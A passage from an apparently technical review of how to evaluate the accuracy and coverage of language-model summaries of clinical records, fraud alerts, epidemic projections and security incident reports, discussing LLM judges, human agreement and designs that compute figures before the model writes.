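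Twenty of the model's texts scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked parts of the clinical course, and nine lacked parts of the management plan. The model's texts may have been less complete than the physicians' partly because they were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 204.

The correctness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clinicians did not have the patients' full records. They could notice an implausible statement or a conflict between the two texts, but they could easily have missed a plausible wrong dose that appeared in only one text. They reported no invented information, but they could have missed it for the same reason. Omissions may have been easier to spot than usual, since the physician's text often showed what the model's text lacked. The hospital had also switched off editing for the study, whereas clinicians who use the tool in routine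 care must review and edit each draft.

Physicians' texts are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes from 53 consultations with the transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note. Over half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts, though a concise note can legitimately omit some.

Evaluations published in 2026 still suggest that omissions are the larger problem. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Lin and colleagues report 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries from a tool built into their record system. The physicians flagged 46 omissions and only five invented statements. One of the five changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which could lead a physician towards the wrong treatment.

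Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 25 hospital stays. Their software proposed up to ten missing facts per summary, and two board-certified clinicians reviewed them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 facts per summary as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians judged only the proposed facts, or lower, because a fact counted even if only one clinician confirmed it.

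Products already in use make similar mistakes. A companion to the study by Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into notes. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes on telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

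### How an error passes into later summaries

Once a generated note is in the patient's record, it becomes source data for the next summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes how an unsupported diagnosis might enter the record. A doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, but only because the patient has asked about it many times. A language model then lists recurrence as a possibility the doctors are considering. The next model to summarize the record is likely to include the possible recurrence because it is now in the source data.

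To measure how often this second step happens, the researchers took the records of 300 hospital stays that predate language models. A model rephrased one passage in each record to make a control version. For the altered version, it also added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility. A second model, Gemma 4, then summarized each version. The researchers counted the diagnosis as passed on if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control.

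When a false diagnosis was planted in a patient's record, the model repeated it in 24.6% of cases if it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. Among five other models, the rate for related diagnoses ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records also repeated the most planted diagnoses, which makes sense because a model that reports its source carefully will also report the source's mistakes.

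The models turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. Their summaries were therefore faithful to the altered record, and checking them against it would have found nothing wrong. Standard quality scores also barely changed, because the error was only a phrase or so in a long text.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record, while most of the others were reasonable. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the later summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. These counts can't be read as rates, because the researchers chose half the pairs for having a diagnosis that carried over. The experiment also did not measure how often models introduce such diagnoses themselves, and it followed the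 error through only one further summary.

Generated notes also had an effect without a planted error, though a smaller one. When Liu and colleagues inserted ordinary model-written summaries into the records, later summaries were slightly worse than when they inserted the same amount of text copied from clinicians' notes. The later summaries were longer and contained more claims that were not in the clinician's own summary. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the cause was the content of the generated notes, not their style.

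Fraud records could carry errors forward in the same way. Suppose the investigator in the furniture case releases the payment but pastes a generated phrase, "possible account takeover", into the closing note. When the customer's next large payment triggers an alert, the new summary may mention a previous suspected takeover. That sentence would match the record, but it would give the next investigator another reason to block a genuine payment.

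## Measuring accuracy and coverage

A data summary can avoid wrong figures simply by giving few figures, so checking one takes two scores. Accuracy is the share of the text's numerical claims that the source data confirms. Coverage is the share of the facts the reader needs that the text contains. Suppose the investigator receives this version of the alert about the €1,840 payment:

> The payment of €1,840 is twelve times the customer's average of €92, and its size raised the fraud score most. It came from a new device during a burst of payments. The score is above the threshold of 0.70.

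### Checking what the text states

The checker first splits the text into claims. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, define an atomic claim as a statement that conveys a single fact and makes sense without its context. "Its size raised the fraud score most" therefore becomes "The amount of this payment raised its fraud score more than any other feature did". The alert contains five numerical claims:

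| Claim | Check against the source data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The payment was €1,840 | payment record: €1,840 | verified |
| The customer's average is €92 | payment history: €92 | verified |
| The payment is twelve times the average | 1,840 ÷ 92 = 20 | contradicted |
| The amount raised the score most | +0.34, against +0.22, +0.19 and −0.04 | verified |
| The score is above 0.70 | 0.81 > 0.70 | verified |

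This accuracy score covers only statements with a figure that can be recomputed, so it excludes phrases such as "a new device" and "a burst of payments". A text can therefore have perfect accuracy and still be unfaithful if it includes an invented statement without a figure, such as "the customer has recently been abroad".

The way the checker splits the text affects the result. If it counted the threshold's value as a separate claim, it would find five correct claims out of six. It also can't check a claim it fails to extract. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that looks for numerical errors in scientific papers. Two language models from different families extract the statements independently, and each must record where the number appears, which guards against checking a statement the paper never made.

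Next, the checker finds the source cells. Yang and colleagues instructed their LLM judge to check whether each copied value exists in the table and belongs to the right entity, row or column. "The customer's largest payment was €92" would fail because the €92 in the record is the average payment. Their judge stops at the first error it finds, so its results can be used to count flawed texts but not the wrong claims in each text.

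The checker then recomputes each figure. The system for scientific papers does this in ordinary Python code, with a fixed function for each of eleven kinds of check, including ratios, differences, rounded values and the totals of table rows. Claims in free-form reports don't always fit such a list, so *MM-ReportBench* turns each claim into a question and has three language models write database queries to answer it. A claim counts as verified if at least two of the three agree within 1%.

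Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a fixed calculation because the models can share a misunderstanding. All three might average the past year's payments when the text meant the past month's. Accepting €1,850 for €1,840 is harmless, but the same tolerance would accept 0.70 for a score of 0.695, even though 0.695 is below the bank's threshold.

Finally, each claim gets a label. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) uses "support", "refute" and "not enough info", the last for claims that the table lacks the data to check. Unverifiable figures have to stay in the total, or a model could invent them without lowering its accuracy. If the alert added "this is the customer's ninth alert this year" and the record didn't list earlier alerts, counting that claim would lower accuracy from four out of five to four out of six, while dropping it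 would leave accuracy unchanged.

The same guidelines allow rounding, and they let a claim pass if its main part is supported, even if a side clause can't be verified. That is too lenient for a fraud alert. "Three payments came within ten minutes because a thief has the card" could pass because its first half is supported. *LOOMSUM* (2026) covers long documents that combine text and tables, and uses an LLM judge to rate the figure, the interpretation and the link between them separately. The figure must have the right value, metric, entity, unit, direction and period. Support for the figure and the interpretation does not establish the link, so the claim about the thief would fail.

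With the labels in place, the calculation is simple:

**Accuracy = verified numerical claims ÷ all numerical claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80**

Every claim has the same weight, so the score would still be 0.80 if the alert read "1.2 times the average", even though that would make the payment look ordinary.

### Checking what the text leaves out

Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts the reader needs. Someone has to write that list before reading the summary, because the summary will otherwise influence what they include. For *MM-ReportBench*, people extracted five to ten key points from a reference report for each task and confirmed the figures with database queries. But a language model had drafted the reference reports, so the people editing them could easily have missed a fact that was absent from every draft.

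Suppose the fraud investigator needs six facts:

| Needed fact | What the alert contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and customer's average | €1,840 and €92 | covered |
| Main reason for the score | the amount | covered |
| Device | new | covered |
| Score against the threshold | above 0.70 | covered |
| Rapid payments | "a burst", without the number or the interval | partly covered |
| Account's age | nothing | missing |

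A partly covered fact earns half a point:

**Coverage = (covered facts + ½ × partly covered facts) ÷ needed facts = (4 + 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.75**

The half point is a convention, and so is marking the first fact as covered. The alert gives both amounts correctly but gets their ratio wrong, so a stricter checker might mark the fact as partly covered, which would lower the score to 0.67. The formula also gives the account's age no more weight than any other fact.

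Suppose the whole alert read "The score is above the threshold of 0.70." Its only claim is correct, so accuracy is 1.00, but it covers one fact in six, so coverage is 0.17. The investigator also learns nothing new from it. An alert that stated all six facts correctly but added six invented figures would have coverage of 1.00 and poor accuracy.

Averaging the two scores, as *MM-ReportBench* does, hides this difference. The five-claim alert averages 0.775, and so would a text with full coverage but 45% of its numerical claims wrong. Datta and colleagues treat correctness and coverage as separate requirements for their epidemic summaries.

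*MM-ReportBench* also calculates coverage from each sentence's similarity to the key points. This method is repeatable and handles paraphrase, but a sentence can resemble a key point and still contain the wrong figure. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, found a related problem with short texts about hotels, where semantic similarity scores stayed high if a text was on the right topic, even when a small detail was unsupported.

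Measuring both accuracy and coverage can show whether a system makes fewer errors only because it says less. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used texts written by a larger model to train small models to describe weather data, ice hockey games, phones and other subjects. The trained models made fewer errors than untrained models of the same size. They also covered more, according to two LLM judges, so they had not reduced their errors by leaving things out.

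### When two LLM judges disagree

Many claims cannot be checked by recomputing a figure, and researchers often have thousands of texts to grade. They usually use an LLM judge, and the choice of judge can change the result.

One example is the study in which Kochelka and colleagues found models almost as faithful to false data as to true data. The nine models described true facts, altered (counterfactual) versions of them, and fictional versions with invented names. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in four languages. The researchers graded 540 texts themselves to refine the judge's instructions, then graded another 108 that they had not used for that purpose.

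| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for counterfactual data, in points on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Agreement with human labels, 540 tuning texts | 0.712 | 0.555 |
| Agreement with human labels, 108 held-out texts | 0.711 | 0.350 |
| Same score as the human label, held-out texts | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kimi's agreement held up on the new texts, while DeepSeek's fell sharply, even though the researchers had tuned the instructions using DeepSeek.

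If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have reported a clear effect. On the tuning texts, 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human label, but its errors depended on the kind of data, which an overall figure cannot show. The judges also disagreed about what was wrong with the texts. When the largest models wrote about data they had classified as counterfactual, DeepSeek found invented information in 10.7% of the texts and Kimi in 0.7%. The low rates of invention reported for these models therefore depend heavily on Kimi's judgments being correct.

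Kimi's scores were also biased. On the texts that people had graded, they were too high by 0.35 points when the data was true and by 0.16 when it was counterfactual. The 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty measured with Kimi, so the real penalty could be zero. Repeating the grading with identical instructions changed 8.9% of Kimi's scores and 11.1% of DeepSeek's.

A small average penalty can hide serious errors. Llama 4 Scout, for example, replaced the supplied date of the Battle of White Mountain, 2013, with the real one, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Telling the models to treat the supplied data as authoritative didn't reduce the penalty. An LLM judge that has also learned the battle's real date might accept 1620, but code that compares the year in the text with the year in the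 record would always flag the mismatch.

The human labels have limits too. Each text had only one label, and none of the labellers spoke Upper Sorbian, one of the four languages. The data consisted of small sets of general-knowledge facts, so the agreement figures may not hold for medical records or security alerts.

### When people disagree

Human labels are a good standard only if people agree on what counts as an error, and agreement varies with the kind of error. In the study by Song and colleagues, three annotators reviewed 240 of the texts. Their agreement on incorrect facts was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement on "misleading" or "not checkable" statements was much lower, and sometimes worse than chance.

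GPT-5.1, the main judge in that study, ranked the systems much as the annotators did, with a correlation above 0.90. This agreement supports using GPT-5.1 to choose between systems, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find errors in a particular text, because mistakes on individual texts can cancel out in an average.

Agreement was far worse when Schmidtová and colleagues asked 124 crowd workers to mark the exact words that were wrong in short hotel descriptions. Two workers checked each description against a longer one of the same hotel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their marks was 0.11 to 0.20 when the marks had to fall on the same words and name the same type of error, and 0.28 to 0.34 when the type could differ.

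Part of the problem was carelessness. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views of the Hudson River. The travel company's own experts reviewed a sample of the workers' error marks and found no error in slightly over half of the cases. False marks were more common for longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact marked it as unsupported. A hurried reviewer with a long patient record could easily make the same mistake.

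These were lay people judging promotional prose, which leaves more room for opinion than a table of payments. The language models did no better at reproducing the human marks. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. Both models are now old, but the results show that one model can be too strict a judge and another too lenient on the same material.

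A simple count of shared words tracked people's judgements of the hotel texts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63. It would work badly for the fraud alert, because the correct ratio of 20 would lower the score by not appearing in the record, while "the customer's largest payment was €92" would raise it by repeating a figure that does.

### What security analysts check

Experts often look for things that a claim-by-claim comparison would miss. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to turn such expectations into a checklist for reports on security alerts. Most of the practitioners' organizations had no written criteria. The checklist's eleven criteria fall into three groups: whether the report helps someone decide what to do, whether it explains what happened, and whether another person could verify the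 analysis.

The practitioners complained about reports that were correct but unhelpful. One said that reports often just list the internet addresses that communicated, leaving the reader to find out what those systems do. The checklist therefore includes items on whether the report gives the device's role, compares its behaviour with normal traffic, and explains any claim that maintenance caused the alert. These items could serve as the list of needed facts for a coverage score. Okada and colleagues expect reviewers to select the items that fit each report, and used 10 to 15 per report in their own evaluation.

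They then built an LLM judge around the checklist. It scores each item once from the question alone and once after breaking the question into points specific to the report, then combines the results. Practitioners and researchers had also rated 50 reports, 40 from real security centres and ten written by a language model. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, depending on which language model was used as the judge.

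With the strongest models, the elaborate procedure barely improved the ranking of items. GPT-4.1 reached 0.64 with it and 0.63 with the single question. But the procedure reduced the typical gap from the human score from 1.27 points to 0.88 on a five-point scale, mainly because the single question produced scores that were too high. None of the 40 real reports described a confirmed attack, so the test provides little evidence about reports on actual intrusions.

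The procedure made a clearer difference in finding weaknesses. Okada and colleagues planted defects in good reports, for instance by keeping a conclusion but removing the reasons for it. Across 44 such reports, the full judge identified 29 defects clearly and 9 partly, and missed 6. The simple judge identified 16 clearly and 15 partly, and missed 13.

Experienced practitioners and a language model disagreed about which judge gave more accurate feedback. Three practitioners rated the accuracy of the simple judge's comments at 4.00 out of 5 and the full judge's at 3.67, and one said the full judge sometimes overemphasized minor issues. The language model rated the simple judge's comments at 4.15 and the full judge's at 4.41. Three people are too few to settle which comments were more accurate, but the disagreement is a reason not to let one language model certify another.

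The checklist judge also scores the report without access to the logs behind it. It can detect that a report never compares the traffic with an earlier period, but it could pass a report with an invented comparison. Its scores measure coverage and reasoning better than faithfulness, so a security team would still have to check the figures against the logs.

### Rating explanations and testing for experts' criteria

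Explanations of predictions are harder to score, because their users care about qualities such as clarity and usefulness, which can't be checked against a table. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictive models on eight such qualities. They compared its ratings with those of 48 people recruited online, who rated explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The correlation was 0.693 across 32 pairs of average ratings.

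Those pairs came from only four text explanations, each rated on eight qualities. Part of the correlation probably comes from differences between the qualities, since both people and the model may rate most explanations higher for clarity than for transparency. The correlation varied widely when each quality was measured separately. It was −0.894 for whether an explanation would help someone take the right next step, so the model nearly reversed the human order. Four explanations are too few for a firm conclusion, but that quality is the closest to an investigator's decision.

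GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are also doubtful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues removed inputs from the predictive model in the explanation's order of importance and measured how much the prediction changed. The faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of this test (−0.127). A judge can assess from the explanation alone whether it sounds faithful, but needs the feature attributions to check its ranks, signs and values. The researchers recommend LLM ratings for large-scale screening, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

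*T-FIX* tests only whether an explanation uses the criteria that experts in the field use. Ten specialists in medicine, astronomy and psychology helped write the criteria for seven tasks, starting from lists that a language model had compiled from the literature. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that age over 65 increases the risk.

GPT-5-mini splits each explanation into claims, discards unsupported or irrelevant ones, and groups the rest by criterion. A group scores 1 if it fully matches the criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't. Each remaining claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims score 0. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, including the discarded ones. If two claims match fully, one partly and one not at all, the explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625.

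The half point is the same as in the coverage formula, but the denominator is the number of claims, not the number of needed facts. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age could therefore score 1.00. Havaldar and colleagues reason that a good explanation seldom needs every criterion, so they examine the range of criteria across a whole set of cases instead. This does not solve the problem of omissions for a single alert.

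Explanations of sepsis predictions from health records scored only 0.30 to 0.56 across six models and four prompting methods. Explanations of a conversation's politeness scored 0.64 to 0.90. The scores mostly had little or no relation to whether the predictions were right. A model can predict sepsis correctly but cite reasons a clinician wouldn't use, or cite sensible reasons for a wrong prediction.

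The specialists largely agreed with the labels, but medicine needed extra rounds of revision because its criteria often combine several symptoms. In the main check of the method, doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the specialists, annotated 35 explanations. The test shows whether a text resembles expert reasoning, but finding out whether such a text helps an expert decide would take a separate study.

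### Choosing between code, a judge and an expert

Recomputation is the best way to check any claim that code can trace to particular cells, such as a copied value, a total, a ratio, a ranking or a comparison with a threshold. It gives the same answer each time for the same cells and rules, and it can run on every alert before the investigator opens it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* labels findings that come only from a language model as "not mechanically verified". A similar label in a fraud alert would show the investigator which sentences to compare with the record.

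An LLM judge is more useful for checking statements that code can't, such as a claim about a cause or the word "unusual", and for comparing systems over thousands of texts. The team using it should first test it on held-out texts that people have labelled. To compare two kinds of data, the team should measure the judge's agreement with those labels separately for each kind, since its scores can be more inflated for one than the other.

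An overall score from a judge is a poor way to detect omissions. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Asking about each needed fact in turn at least tells the judge what to look for, but it takes time. With GPT-4.1 mini, the security checklist took 196 seconds and cost about four cents for ten questions about one report. That delay is acceptable for a centre that reviews one or two reports a day, but too long for an investigator waiting to block a card.

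Only someone who knows the work can list the facts a summary needs, decide whether a true statement misleads, and judge how much harm an error could do. Experts can't read every summary twice, so they might review the summaries that fail recomputation and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be large if serious errors are rare. Even if an expert finds no serious errors in 100 randomly chosen summaries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

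## Computing the figures before the model writes

A system can calculate the figures in ordinary code before the model writes, rather than only checking the finished text for errors. For the card payment, the code would calculate the ratio to the customer's average, compare the score with the threshold, rank the feature attributions and give the model a short list of results to put into sentences. The model would no longer do the division, but it could still miscopy the ratio or add a cause that is not on the list.

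Template systems already computed the figures first, then put them into fixed sentences instead of passing them to a language model. The harder part is choosing what to compute. A fraud alert has a few obvious comparisons, whereas a set of epidemic projections allows thousands, many of them meaningless.

### From epidemic projections to sentences

EpiNarrate, the system that Datta and colleagues built to summarize such projections, uses explicit rules to make that choice. Its data come from the Scenario Modeling Hub, a US project that combines the work of several research teams. In the hub's 19th round, eight teams projected COVID-19 hospitalizations and deaths from April 2025 to April 2026, as Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination Campaigns*. Scenario A had no vaccination, and the other four combined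 two choices:

| Who gets the vaccine | Start in mid-August | Start in late June |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups | B | C |
| Everyone eligible | D | E |

A language model first reads the written descriptions of the scenarios and identifies their dimensions, here the target group and the starting date. It also arranges the values in a partial order, which ranks some items and leaves others unranked. The target group is the main choice, so the model places "high-risk groups" and "everyone eligible" at the same level as different policies, with the two starting dates below each as variants. If the model misread a description, the error would affect every later calculation.

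Next, the system adds aggregates (totals, ranges or averages) to the data. Scenarios B and C are variants of one policy, so it can combine them into a single entry for high-risk vaccination. Five scenarios have 31 possible combinations, counting single scenarios (2⁵ − 1). For each combination, the system calculates the lowest, highest and average of the median projections, by age group and outcome.

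Three rules then determine which entries the system may compare:

- Two vaccination scenarios must differ in exactly one dimension. B against D shows the effect of vaccinating more people, but B against E does not, because the starting date changes too.
- The system may compare the scenario without vaccination with a group of scenarios that have something in common, such as A with B and C together.
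- Two groups must match on every dimension except the one of interest. B and C against D and E is valid, because each group contains one early and one late campaign.

For each valid pair, code calculates the percentage change in deaths and hospitalizations. The system applied the rules less strictly than its developers describe. A detailed version of the second rule forbids combining B with D because they are different policies, but the comparison table for round 19 includes that combination.

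Another step looks for surprising figures in the projections for individual states. It uses a maximum-entropy model to calculate the values expected from the overall totals for each region and type of measure alone. The further a projection is from its expected value, the more surprising it is. In Alaska, for instance, people aged 65 and over account for 86% of projected deaths, compared with 75–80% nationally. Epidemiology experts reviewed the 15 top-ranked facts and considered only a third worth keeping. Some of the others were badly explained because the text compared a state with "the MaxEnt expectation" without giving the expected value or naming the vaccination policy.

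Finally, the model writes the summary. Before each bullet point, it has to write notes that list the comparisons it is using, their values and any arithmetic, and confirm that every number in the bullet appears in the notes. The system removes the notes from the finished text but stores them, so a reviewer can trace a sentence back to a row of the data. A simple search also finds any comparison missing from the notes.

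### Three rounds of COVID-19 projections

Datta and colleagues tested EpiNarrate on three rounds for which experts had already written summaries. An LLM judge checked the numerical claims and measured how many of the experts' findings each text covered, counting partial coverage as half.

| Round | EpiNarrate: claims verified | EpiNarrate: coverage | GPT-5.5: claims verified | GPT-5.5: coverage |
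|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% of 26 | 0.62 | 100% of 15 | 0.28 |
| 18 | 89% of 34 | 0.44 | 88% of 28 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 100% of 30 | 0.78 | 100% of 13 | 0.35 |

EpiNarrate ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. It had better coverage than GPT-5.5 but no advantage in accuracy. In rounds 17 and 19, GPT-5.5 made about half as many numerical claims as EpiNarrate, and all of them were verified. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, with 75% of its claims verified in round 17 and 60% in round 18. In round 19, it described the COVID-19 projections as an influenza study.

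In round 18, EpiNarrate and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, only 0.04 apart. The experts' list for round 19 had seven findings, so half a mark was worth 0.07. If the round 18 list was about as long, the gap was less than half a mark.

EpiNarrate also had more data. Its code used the full table, while the directly prompted models received a random sample of rows containing only the medians and the two ends of the 95% intervals. GPT-5.5 may have missed some findings because the relevant rows were not in its sample. A fairer test would have let the model query the whole table.

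Removing one part of EpiNarrate at a time gives better evidence for the design. Without the partial order, coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.28, although the claims the model did make were still correct. Without the notes, the model made 46 numerical claims instead of 30, and only 70% of them passed the judge's check. The second result is harder to interpret because the judge looked for each number in the notes first, so removing them also removed its easiest way to confirm a correct figure.

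The notes also make the check lenient, because a number can pass just by appearing in them. The round 19 summary has a perfect score but contains a serious mistake, the claim that moving from high-risk vaccination in mid-August to vaccinating everyone from late June would increase deaths by 2.6%. Elsewhere in the summary, widening the campaign and starting it earlier each reduce deaths by 2–3%. The comparison table lists the wider campaign first and the narrower one second, so the 2.6% is probably the increase from vaccinating fewer people. The model seems to have reversed the comparison and added the change of date, but the judge still passed the bullet point.

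That sentence might lead an official to reject the better policy. Nande and colleagues estimate that extending vaccination from high-risk groups to everyone eligible would avert another 26,000 hospitalizations, and that starting earlier would avert about 15,000 more.

In another generated summary, the source data showed deaths changing by −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, but the model wrote that deaths fell by 6.6% to 8.4%. The judge did catch this error. In both cases the model had the right numbers but described them incorrectly, so supplying correct figures does not guarantee an accurate summary.

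### Fixing the direction and the wording

Code can also settle what a number means before the model writes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, call this claim-locked reporting. For each claim, their system stores the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state the claim. Code then prints the numbers and the direction, and the model writes only the connecting sentences.

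The main comparison was between locked reports and a template in which code also printed the figures but the model chose which findings and numbers to include. Fan and colleagues ran both repeatedly on the same brain-imaging results. The numbers in different runs overlapped by 98.5% for locked reports, 61.1% for the template and 32.3% when the model wrote freely. This overlap measures consistency, so a high percentage doesn't mean the reports are correct.

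A second test checked whether reports stated the direction of clinical trial results correctly. Members of the research team read 120 reports per method. Seventeen template reports and 14 freely written ones reversed the result. No locked report did, though four left the direction unclear. The locked system copied the direction from a label that people had already assigned, so the test did not measure whether the system could work out the direction itself. The test also excluded trials that found no significant difference, where a model might invent an effect.

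One of the freely written reports reversed the trial's result but still received a perfect automatic faithfulness score, because all its numbers appeared in the source. EpiNarrate's sentence about rising deaths passed its check for much the same reason.

Locking a claim can also keep a figure together with a qualification it needs. In one of the brain-imaging datasets, 10,041 connections differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. After the analysis accounted for body mass index, which also defined the two groups, only eight still differed. A report that gave only the first number would be numerically correct but badly misleading. The locked claim always includes both numbers, but only because the designers foresaw the problem.

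### Handing one step back to the model

In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) measured what happens when a language model takes over one of the steps that code would otherwise do. They work at Eight Sleep, which sells sleep-tracking products, and the texts were for ordinary users, not experts. The data covered 280 nights from 20 users. For each night, code compared the measurements with the user's usual values, chose which measurement to report, decided which causes the record supported, and put the results in a brief. One of six language models then wrote the text.

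Cheng and colleagues counted three kinds of error:

- A **number error** is a numerical claim that the computed facts contradict or do not support. One text put a night's sleep 1 hour 38 minutes below average when the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.
- A **selection error** occurs when the text reports a different measurement from the one the designers' rule selects.
- An **attribution error** occurs when the text names a cause that the record does not support, such as late caffeine that the user never logged.

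The rate of number errors is a share of all numerical claims, while the other two rates are shares of texts. The table gives averages over the six models.

| What the model did besides writing | Number errors | Selection errors | Attribution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Made the comparisons | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Chose the measurement | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
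| Assigned the causes | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Prepared the brief | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Everything, in one prompt with examples | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

Early mistakes caused errors in later steps. When the model made the comparisons, selection errors rose too, because code still chose the measurement but was choosing from wrong figures. Errors also returned when a model prepared the brief, the list of facts that goes to the writer, even though all the analysis was complete by then. Code should therefore prepare the brief as well.

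Models made attribution errors much less often when one prompt covered the whole task than when a model had the separate job of assigning causes. A model that has to look for causes may be more likely to supply them. More capable models were not less prone to these errors. When assigning causes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made attribution errors in 43.6% of its texts, compared with 10.3% for the much cheaper GPT-5 nano.

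The result on number errors is the most reliable, because a subtraction has one right answer. The selection errors show only that the models departed from the company's rule, which the code followed by design. Nobody tested whether the measurement the code chose was the most useful for the user. Cheng and colleagues' own figures show that their design cost slightly more than the single prompt with examples for all six models, although they describe it as cheaper than both kinds of single prompt they tried.

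### Security incident reports

Besides correct arithmetic, a report on a cyberattack needs the correct order of events, the stage the attack has reached and the reason for the response. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) takes all three from an automated defence system. In the paper's example, the system estimates a 78% probability that an intruder is moving from one computer to another. It identifies the events and times behind that estimate and chooses to cut a computer off from the network.

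Code turns this output into labelled text fields. The language model gets instructions to use only these fields and to write more cautiously when the probability is low. DeepFaith then splits the report into claims and calculates the share that the fields support. If the share is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

In staged attacks on a test network, 92% of DeepFaith's claims had support, compared with 68% when the same model worked from less processed output without these instructions. Without the final check, the figure was 86%, so most of the improvement came from the fields and the instructions. The model was Llama 2, from 2023. Smaller, newer models reached 84–90% in the same system.

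Reports that contain errors can still pass the threshold. The example report passes with a score of 0.83, so about one in six of its claims could lack support. DeepFaith uses the same score to decide which reports to rewrite and to measure its own success, so a flaw in the score would affect both. No security analysts evaluated the reports.

Phan and colleagues argue that a language model should communicate verified evidence, not reason about an attack on its own. They cite *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), which describes the experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents mentioned earlier. Kramer and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied the last step of an investigation, when an analyst summarizes the findings for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. Summaries the model wrote alone left out critical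 details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%.

Kramer and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the security reasoning to work alone. This supports DeepFaith's design, which leaves the analysis to a separate defence system. But the better summaries in their experiment came from analysts and models working together, whereas DeepFaith relies on an automatic check. Because the check treats the defence system's output as the truth, it cannot detect when that system has misjudged the stage of the attack, which an analyst might notice.

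### What the code leaves out

A system that reports only computed facts will omit anything its designers did not think to compute. DeepFaith's developers also tested a template that copied the evidence into fixed sentences. It rarely invented events (an error rate of 5.2%, against 6.1% for DeepFaith), but its rate of missing critical evidence was 22.5%. The template results call for some caution because Phan and colleagues also report that 28% of its claims lacked support, which is odd for text copied from the evidence.

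EpiNarrate's rules compare one scenario with another, so they cannot produce much of what epidemiologists include in their own summaries, such as peak dates and caveats about what the models left out. For round 18, the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024) began its summary by saying that hospitalizations would start to rise in late summer, peak between mid-December and mid-January, and reach about the previous season's level if the virus kept evading immunity and the vaccine advice stayed the same. The experts also noted that the models had not calculated separate figures for high-risk people in younger age groups.

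The coverage score does not count such omissions because it excludes the experts' caveats and their descriptions of how the epidemic develops. EpiNarrate's score of 0.78 therefore covers only the scenario findings. Datta and colleagues criticize GPT-5.5 for missing the two peaks projected in round 19, but this omission did not affect its coverage score either.

Uncertainty can disappear in the same way. Nande and colleagues estimate that an earlier start averts 15,000 hospitalizations, with a 95% interval from −3,000 to 33,000, so the benefit could be zero. They call an additional benefit "likely". In EpiNarrate's summary, an earlier start reduces deaths by 2.0% to 2.6%. The two ends of that range come from two comparisons of median projections. A reader could easily mistake it for an uncertainty interval and take the benefit as more certain than it is.

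Designers can add rules for peaks and intervals, but each rule takes expert time. Fan and colleagues' method needs a new list of claim types, named items and known risks for each field. It also passes on any error in the original analysis.

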